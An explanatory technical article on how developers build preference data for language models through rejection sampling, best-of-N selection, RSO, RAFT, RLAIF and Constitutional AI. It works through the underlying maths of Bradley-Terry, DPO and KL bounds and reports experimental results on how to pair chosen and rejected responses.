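# Rejection sampling and AI feedback (RLAIF) as ways of building preference data for language models

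## What preference data is and where the two methods enter

Preference data consists of comparisons between responses, which developers use to train language models. Each preference pair contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). Developers train a model on these pairs after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions, to steer it toward answers that people find helpful and safe. People once marked every pair, but two methods now produce pairs without asking a person about each one. Rejection sampling draws many responses from a model and keeps some based on their scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model labels which response is better.

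### One prompt, from draw to record

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on chatbot answers. The example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The human rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

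Both answers are sampled from a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks tokens one at a time from those probabilities, so repeating a prompt usually gives a different response. Researchers therefore describe the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses, before anyone samples candidate answers from it.

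Responses drawn from the model being trained are on-policy data. The South African pair is not on-policy for a developer training a third model, and this can matter a good deal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of teaching the language model Index SLM to refuse unsafe requests. When the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, which the SFT model would hardly ever have produced, training made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. Neither problem occurred when the developers prompted the SFT model to write the refusal itself.

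Next, someone judges the responses. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes how an annotator writes a prompt, reads two responses from two variants of the model, and picks one under written guidelines, which differ for helpfulness and safety. The annotator also grades the choice on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Meta also favored comparisons because its SFT model's answers were already often as good as the ones annotators wrote by hand.

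Each finished record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, sometimes with the grade attached. It need not show how the developer obtained the two responses or who compared them, so the developer can change either step without changing the rest of the process. In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses, perhaps five or sixty-four, and uses a score to select which of them enter the data. In RLAIF, an AI model compares the responses instead of a person.

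Rejection sampling and AI feedback arrived separately. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, drew up to 64 answers per question from an OpenAI model that browsed the web, and kept the one that scored highest, with no further training. Anthropic then used the method to collect data for the assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), gathering 52,000 helpfulness comparisons in which crowdworkers judged responses chosen by rejection sampling, most often from 16 draws. Later that year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, also at Anthropic, drew just two responses to each harmful prompt and had a model judge them instead of crowdworkers. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team used rejection sampling to train its chat model on the best of several draws.

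A developer can easily combine the two methods by drawing several candidates from the SFT model, having an AI judge score each one, and recording the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected response. Because the developer uses the same scores to select and label responses, one that the judge overrates is more likely to enter the data and, once there, more likely to be mislabelled.

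### What training does with a pair

To learn from a mark, a developer needs a rule that ties it to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

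Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first response, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A gap of three points implies 95%, and equal scores imply 50%. Comparisons can therefore show how far a response is ahead of another response to the same prompt, but not whether it is good in absolute terms. The model also assumes that all judges share one scale. Real annotators differ in expertise and values, and Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring this can bias the scores.

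A reward model estimates them. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single number. Then they train it on preference pairs to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen response one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. The result is a rough instrument. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94% of the safety pairs in which they had called one response significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which the difference was negligible. A developer who uses such a model to pick among many good candidates is often working at the 55% end.

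In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. On its own, this training leads to text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference policy, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. If the policy stops producing responses that made up half of the old probability and doubles the probability of each remaining response, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

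Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

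$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers average over all the pairs:

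$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference. The logarithm $\Delta_w$ measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and $\Delta_l$ measures the same for the rejected response. The factor $\beta$ scales these changes into rewards; the smaller it is, the further the policy has to move before a preference counts as learned. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

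Before the first update, the policy and the reference are usually identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the two logarithms must differ by 10 to give a 73% preference. For example, the chosen response might become 148 times more likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely, which is a change of about 2.5% per token over a response of 200 tokens.

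Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how much each pair affects training. A pair has the most effect when the policy ranks its two responses in the wrong order, and the effect shrinks once the order is right. When they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so a policy can lower it by making both less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. The choice of rejected response therefore matters as well as the choice of preferred response.

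### Three meanings of "rejection sampling"

In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert ranks the method among the most widely used and least documented in the field. People use the name for different procedures, which is part of the problem.

Lambert uses "rejection sampling" to mean fine-tuning on the best responses. The developer draws several responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the top ones exactly as in SFT, as Llama 2's developers did. This method uses no preference pairs, and the model learns nothing from the discarded responses. Best-of-N, a closely related method, skips the training step and returns the highest-scoring response to the user. WebGPT used best-of-N under the name "rejection sampling".

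Other developers use "rejection sampling" to mean building pairs from scored candidates. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check whether an action in a graphical interface had its intended effect, calls its version "rejection-sampled DPO". For each pair of before and after images, the developers drew five responses from the model in training. They sorted responses with the right verdict as chosen and those with the wrong verdict as rejected, then paired up to two wrong ones with right ones. Many of the 880 training cases dropped out, for instance because all five responses were right or all five were wrong, and 559 pairs remained. The check covers only the verdict, so a chosen response may still reach it by bad reasoning. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta uses rejection sampling to find good responses for the image-reading part of Llama 3, then reuses the leftovers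 as on-policy rejected responses.

Both take their name from an older statistical algorithm, which samples from a distribution that can't be sampled directly by drawing from an easier one and accepting each draw with a suitable probability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied it to the policy that DPO is trying to estimate. Statistically, the best pairs for that estimate would come from the policy itself, which does not exist yet. So they drew 64 candidates from the SFT model and accepted each with a probability of roughly $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the remaining candidates. At their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, the top candidate is always accepted, one a point lower is accepted 14% of the time, and one two points lower about 2%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top candidate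 is accepted, and the algorithm becomes the ordinary keep-the-best procedure. They object to that extreme because it relies too heavily on the reward model. Their own reward model gives some grounds for caution, since it matched the human choice in 73% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% of comparisons between assistant responses.

The word "rejected" has two meanings here. In Meta's image-reading data, a response that the sampler discards becomes the rejected response in a pair. The statistical version doesn't use discarded responses, and builds every pair from two responses that the sampler accepted. A reward model then compares the two and labels one chosen and the other rejected.

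### RLAIF and Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from the *Constitutional AI* paper, and Lambert recalls in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that many people confused RLAIF with Constitutional AI when the paper came out. A constitution here is a set of written principles for a model's behaviour. Bai and colleagues used theirs at two points. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses using the principles, and the developers fine-tuned on the rewrites. Then a model compared pairs of responses under a principle, and the developers used the comparisons to help train a reward model. Only this second use is RLAIF. The model supplied all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

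Constitutional AI is thus one way of doing RLAIF, with an extra stage that is not RLAIF. RLAIF also includes using an AI judge to score responses for general quality without a constitution, and feeding a judge's labels straight into DPO, even though DPO involves no reinforcement learning. Constitutions now have a wider role in training. When Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that it now uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

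The distinction between RLAIF and RLHF is less clear, because RLHF also uses an AI, the reward model, to score responses. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the training signal in RLHF therefore doesn't come directly from people. The useful distinction is where the labels come from. A reward model trained on human comparisons extends those people's judgments to new responses, with some errors. An AI labeller relies on an instruction and what it learned in its own training. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on both human and AI labels, and they call it a hybrid.

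## Drawing candidates and selecting by score

In every form of rejection sampling, a developer first draws several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. This only helps if the responses differ and the scores track quality.

### Settings for drawing and scoring

The difference between draws depends mostly on temperature. The software divides the model's raw token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, which makes the draws nearly identical. A temperature of 2 lowers them to 3 to 1. Many developers also limit each choice to the most likely tokens, such as the top 40, to keep out stray words.

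A higher temperature gives the scorer more variety to choose from, but too high a temperature makes the text worse. The best setting also shifts during training. In *Llama 2*, Meta found that an RLHF-trained chat model did best at 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing between 10 and 100 responses. For the non-English data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta first picked temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1, then settled on 0.6 because higher temperatures sometimes made the model switch languages unnaturally.

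As the number of draws grows, the highest reward among them rises while the median stays the same, and Meta's Llama 2 team interpreted the gap as the potential gain from selection. The gain from each extra draw shrinks quickly. In *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, Ye and Ng (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. After a correction for length, the model won 22.9% of comparisons with one draw, 31.0% with the best of 16 and 32.9% with the best of 32. With a 70-billion-parameter model on a different benchmark, going from 16 draws to 32 lowered the win rate slightly. Ye and Ng improved the 8B model's results by using half the draws to revise the best response so far. With 16 draws, this method won 35% of comparisons, more than the best of 32 independent draws.

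The score usually comes from a reward model, though a program can supply it when the task has a checkable answer. A better scorer helps but can take longer to run. In *C2* (2026), two reward models each picked the best of eight responses per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set of picks. The reward model that first writes a rubric led to a win rate of 42.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 39.9% for the other, but took more than twice as long per example. Lambert suggests checking any scorer by training a second model on responses chosen at random from the same draws. If the model trained on the selected responses doesn't beat the one trained on random responses, either the scorer or the draws are giving no useful signal.

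### Selecting per prompt or across all prompts

Lambert describes two selection rules, which keep either the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses in the whole set. Suppose a developer has three prompts and four responses to each. Each row below shows the scores for one prompt.

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

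Selecting per prompt keeps the highest score in each row: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. Selecting the three highest scores in the whole matrix instead keeps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which leaves two responses to the first prompt and none to the second.

Selecting across prompts can be swayed by score differences that don't affect preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 1 to every score in the second row would change no predicted preference, yet that row would then supply all three selected responses. Partly for this reason, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) treat each prompt separately in *RAFT*. They also note that ranking within a prompt makes selection less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

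Comparing responses across prompts makes more sense when a program checks the answers, because "correct" means the same thing for every prompt. But keeping every correct response fills the data with easy prompts, since the model usually gets those right.

### How best-of-N changes the policy

Keeping the best of N draws amounts to sampling from a new policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Assume that no two different responses have the same score. Best-of-N returns $y$ when the highest score among the N draws is exactly that of $y$. All N draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all of them score strictly lower with probability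 $F^-(y)^N$. The difference is the probability that $y$ wins:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

Suppose a model can give only three answers: a bad one 30% of the time, a fair one 60% and a good one 10%. With four draws, best-of-N returns the bad answer with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. It returns the fair one with probability $0.9^4 - 0.3^4$, or 65%, and the good one the remaining 34% of the time. With 16 draws, the good answer's share rises to 81%. These probabilities depend on the order of the rewards, not their sizes, so the good answer gains just as much whether it is barely better than the fair one or far better.

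A language model usually spreads its probability over so many responses that each one is very unlikely. We can then describe a response by its quantile $u$, the share of single draws that it beats. For one draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws falls below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. A response at quantile $u$ beats a fresh draw with probability $u$, which gives a win rate over a single draw of

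$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

The same answer follows without calculus. Each of the $N + 1$ draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw beats the other $N$ with probability $1/(N+1)$.

For the KL divergence from the base distribution, the old density is 1 everywhere, so the ratio of new to old is just $N u^{N-1}$. Under the new density $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, and therefore

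$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| Draws (N) | Win rate over a single draw | KL from the formula, in nats | Exact KL for the three-answer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 2.29 |

These win rates are by the scorer's own judgment, and people may disagree with it, increasingly so as selection gets stronger.

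Many papers used the KL formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and the last column shows why. The good answer starts with a probability of 10%, so it can become at most ten times as likely, and the divergence cannot exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when N draws are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long, open-ended answers. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose at around 20 draws. The win rate of $N/(N+1)$ is also an upper bound, because identical responses tie. Because the KL formula overestimates the divergence, best-of-N moves the policy less than those papers reported, which suggests that it preserves more of the model's other abilities.

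A developer can also keep drawing until a response's score passes a fixed threshold. If a share $w$ of draws passes, this takes $1/w$ draws on average. The accepted response beats a single random draw with probability $1 - w/2$, and the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log(1/w)$ nats. Matching the 94% win rate of best-of-16 takes 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but the divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84, so best-of-N achieves a higher win rate at the same divergence.

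### Statistical rejection sampling

Best-of-N ignores the sizes of the rewards, but the statistical version from Liu and colleagues uses them. They call the full method RSO, for statistical rejection sampling optimization. Its target is the policy that DPO aims for, $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is again the rescaling factor. The sampler draws a response from the SFT model and accepts it with probability $\pi_r / (M\pi_{\text{sft}})$, where $M$ is a constant large enough to keep this at or below one. The probability of drawing a particular response and then accepting it is

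$$\pi_{\text{sft}} \cdot \frac{\pi_r}{M\pi_{\text{sft}}} = \frac{\pi_r}{M},$$

so the accepted responses follow the target. The ratio $\pi_r/\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which makes the smallest workable $M$ equal to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$. The unknown $Z$ cancels, and the acceptance probability becomes $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$.

Strictly, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that any possible response could get. Liu and colleagues instead use the highest reward among the 64 responses they draw, so the accepted responses match the target exactly only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. Their reward model compares pairs of responses, so they compare each candidate with a single random response from the SFT model and use the log-odds of winning as the candidate's reward. A reward of 0 means an even chance of beating that baseline, and a reward of 2 means an 88% chance.

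Take four candidates with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. The table gives each one's probability of acceptance on the first pass.

| Reward | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

After each pass, the sampler removes the responses it has accepted and recalculates $r_{\max}$ from the rest. If it accepts only the top candidate on the first pass at $\beta = 0.5$, the response with a reward of 1.5 is certain to be accepted on the next, and the probability for the one with a reward of 1 rises to 0.37. Liu and colleagues repeat this until they have eight responses. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the sampler selects the eight best of the 64, or does ordinary best-of-N if the developer wants just one. When $\beta$ is very large, it accepts nearly everything, which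 amounts to plain sampling from the SFT model. A developer who trusts the reward model can therefore set $\beta$ low. Of the values 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, Liu and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for summaries, although the judge in that test was the reward model itself.

They trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant. They mainly compared three sources of preference pairs. Ordinary DPO used human-labelled pairs whose responses came from other models. The second source used responses from the SFT model, labelled by the reward model. The third, RSO, added the acceptance step before labelling. They also tested SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), an alternative to DPO that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap in their likelihoods reaches a set margin, and RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best response alone. The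 table shows the percentage of each method's responses that beat the reference responses.

| Method | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, AI judge | Assistant, reward model | Assistant, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 84.4 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO on pairs from the SFT model | 88.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 39.6 |
| SLiC on pairs from the SFT model | 90.2 | 67.3 | 80.8 | 30.7 |
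| RSO | 92.4 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 41.0 |
| RAFT | 74.8 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 25.0 |

The results from the AI judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, are more reliable than those from the reward model, because the reward model had also labelled the training pairs. When PaLM 2-L judged the assistant task, using the model's own responses accounted for 15.6 points of RSO's lead over DPO, and the acceptance step accounted for 1.4. For summaries, the acceptance step accounted for 2.8 of the 4.1 points.

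Human raters also preferred RSO. They compared one response from each source of pairs and chose RSO's summary as the best 48% of the time, the one from ordinary DPO 21%, and the one from unfiltered SFT pairs 10%. On the assistant task, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%. For summaries, raters ranked the unfiltered SFT pairs below ordinary DPO, while both automatic judges ranked them above it. The raters did not see responses from the original SLiC, but RSO's pairs also came first on both tasks when models were trained with a modified version of SLiC's loss. These results are from 2023 and used small models. When Liu and colleagues moved to an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO's lead over DPO, according to the AI judge, was only one point on summaries but 17 on the assistant task.

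In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues at PayPal (2026) apply the acceptance rule to whole pairs, using the gap between the two rewards where RSO uses a single reward. They wanted a shopping assistant that reasons at length only when it needs to, so their reward subtracts a penalty for long reasoning, which is larger on easy requests. Trained with DPO on the accepted pairs, Qwen3-8B made the right tool call 89% of the time and reasoned on 6% of requests. This result also depended on an extra term in the loss that keeps the chosen response likely. Without it, the model made the right call 64% of the time and reasoned on every request.

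### Fine-tuning on the winners

Best-of-N at the point of use requires generating N responses for every answer. Fine-tuning on the winners moves that sampling into training, and teaches the model to produce in one draw what previously took N. In *RAFT* (reward ranked fine-tuning), the developer repeats this process, drawing each new batch of responses from the updated model. Because drawing, scoring and training are separate steps, the developer needs to load only one model at a time. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), typically needs four in memory at once. Dong and colleagues also allow for a KL penalty, which they subtract from the reward before ranking.

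Repeating the loop reduces the number of draws needed. If a model learned the best-of-4 policy perfectly, the best of four new draws from it would be as good as the best of 16 from the original model, and the two rounds would take eight draws per prompt instead of 16. Models don't learn the policy perfectly in practice, but *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that drawing from the updated model was far more sample-efficient than always drawing from the starting one.

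Meta used rejection sampling alone for the first four RLHF versions of *Llama 2* and added PPO on top afterwards. It drew responses only from the largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring responses, so the data was not on-policy for the smaller models.

Up to the third version, Meta trained each version only on the top-scoring responses from the one before it. Overall quality kept rising, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added back the top-scoring responses from all earlier rounds. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

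After pretraining, Meta trained the text side of Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one its reward model ranked highest. For code, it drew from a version specialised in programming. In later rounds, it added instructions on tone and format to the prompt while sampling. Storing each prompt in memory once for all its responses, along with other efficiency measures, more than doubled the sampling speed. Meta then trained the pretrained model on the selected responses and other data, and ran DPO on separate pairs of responses that people had compared.

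Some of the selected code contained bugs, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade each sample for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. To fix this, Meta revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed.

Developers still use this step in 2026. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers drew four responses per question from the model that had finished the first stage, kept those with correct final answers, and favored questions on which the responses agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the selected responses. In *Marathoner* (2026), which trains a model for long software tasks, the responses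 come from a different model, Kimi K3. The developers kept only the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on them.

### What is lost with the rejected responses

Fine-tuning on the winners teaches the model nothing about its bad responses, and it can also drop a prompt when no response to it is good enough. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), the researchers drew eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts from a model that ranks items for a user. They kept at most one response per prompt, and only if it put the right item first, which left 32% of the prompts. After fine-tuning on these responses, the 1.7-billion-parameter model never did better on the development set than it had before.

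Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a more controlled test on a counting task whose answers a program can check. The test compared fine-tuning on correct responses with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to a prompt, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those scoring below it less likely. Each method trained Qwen3-4B-Base using 19,200 responses to the same 100 prompts of mixed difficulty. The base model's accuracy was 67.3%. Fine-tuning on correct responses raised it to 69.6%, and GRPO raised it to 78.8%. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods came from hard problems, on which GRPO scored 58% and fine-tuning on correct responses scored at most 30%.

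The make-up of the kept data may explain part of this. About a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. GRPO also had the advantage of drawing new responses from the current model at each of its 300 steps, whereas the fine-tuning data came from the original model. To test how much this mattered, Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning on a subset of the prompts, with new draws each time. This closed about 30% of the gap. Because he refreshed the draws only three times, the remaining 70% can't be attributed entirely to the value of the failed responses. The experiment also covers only one artificial task.

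Selection can also change behavior that the score doesn't measure. *CacheRL* (2026) kept 673 examples of tool use that GPT-5 had rated at least three out of five. The examples came from data limited to short exchanges and averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. A model trained on them alone used tools in 52% of cases, down from 83%. Mixing the original data back in restored tool use and preserved the improvement in the model's answers.

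For preference data, the most direct comparison is between RAFT and DPO in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Both methods trained on responses from the same SFT model, scored by the same reward model. RAFT used the best of 64 draws and beat the reference summaries 54% of the time, according to the AI judge. DPO used pairs made from only eight draws, with no acceptance step, and won 69% of the time. The model trained on losing responses as well as winning ones therefore did much better with an eighth of the draws, although RAFT had only one round and the two methods use different losses.

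## Choosing which two responses to pair

A developer who trains on losing responses as well as winning ones must choose which two to pair. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and many developers keep only one. Which pair they keep can matter more than how many responses they generate.

### Four pairing rules

Suppose a reward model scores five responses to a prompt at 3.0, 2.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The usual rule, best against worst, pairs the 3.0 response with the 0.2 response. This gives one pair per prompt, with the widest possible reward margin. Another rule, best against random, pairs the 3.0 response with one of the other four at random, so the rejected response is sometimes almost as good as the chosen one.

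A developer can also keep every pair with a large enough margin. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, keep a pair when

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{\tau}\right) > \eta,$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and the worse response, $\eta$ is a threshold and $\tau$ rescales the margin. With $\tau = 1$, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. A threshold of 0.85 therefore keeps the pairs about which the reward model is more than 85% sure, which means a margin above 1.73. Three pairs in the example pass: 3.0 with 0.9, 3.0 with 0.2, and 2.2 with 0.2. A prompt whose responses all score alike contributes nothing, while one with a wide spread can contribute dozens of pairs.

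When a program can check the answers, developers often pair a correct response with an incorrect one. If the responses scored 3.0 and 1.5 pass the check and the other three fail, there are six possible pairs. One of them puts the 1.5 response above the 2.2 response, which reverses the reward model's ranking.

This rule requires at least one right and one wrong answer to each prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, then $k$ sampled answers include both a right and a wrong one with probability $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. With five samples, this probability is 94% for a prompt the model solves half the time, but 41% for one it solves 90% or 10% of the time. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the pairs.

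Khaki and colleagues compared several pairing rules on Llama-2-7B. They drew 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored the responses with a public reward model, and trained with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 300 AlpacaEval questions.

| Pairs used for DPO | Number of pairs | Win rate |
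|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0 | 60.2% |
| The dataset's original pairs | 10,300 | 65.3% |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 72.5% |
| Margin rule, threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 73.8% |
| Margin rule, threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 74.2% |
| Margin rule, threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 79.7% |

Each win rate has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points. With a similar number of pairs, the margin rule leads pairing the best response with the worst by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Its large lead came with six times as many pairs, so it doesn't show that the rule picks better pairs. The extra pairs took almost no extra work to create, because they reuse the same 16 responses.

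More pairs did not always help. On WebGPT prompts, with the same reward model, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 doubled the number of pairs to 70,510 but cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

Two of the runs also give a rough idea of the noise, because they used practically the same rule. Setting $\tau$ to 0.8 with a threshold of 0.85 requires a margin of 1.388, and setting $\tau$ to 1 with a threshold of 0.80 requires 1.386. These settings selected 63,796 and 63,938 pairs from the helpfulness prompts, and the resulting models won 77.3% and 79.7% of comparisons.

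### How far apart the two responses should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that drawing more responses per prompt doesn't reliably improve best-against-worst pairing, even though the best response gets better and the margin gets wider. They drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored them with a reward model, and trained each model with DPO on its own best and worst responses. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or declined as the number of draws grew, and the one model that improved at first got worse later. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they also tested with 400 draws, the length-corrected win rate was 45.2% with five draws, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

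To find out which responses to use instead, Xiao and colleagues treated the rewards for each prompt as roughly normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. From 200 responses, they picked those with the highest and lowest rewards and those with rewards closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They then trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions.

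The best pairing in most cases was $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu - 2\sigma$. Training on these pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than it got from the usual practice of pairing the best and worst of five responses. Pairs with narrow margins did badly. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave 34.63%, still above the 23.75% that the model scored before DPO.

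Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings for this model with 400 responses per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | not applicable |

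Performance drops sharply at both ends and changes little in between. When the chosen response is the highest one, performance is less than a point lower with an average rejected response than with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. The results give much stronger evidence for keeping the rejected response out of the extreme low tail than for placing it at any exact position.

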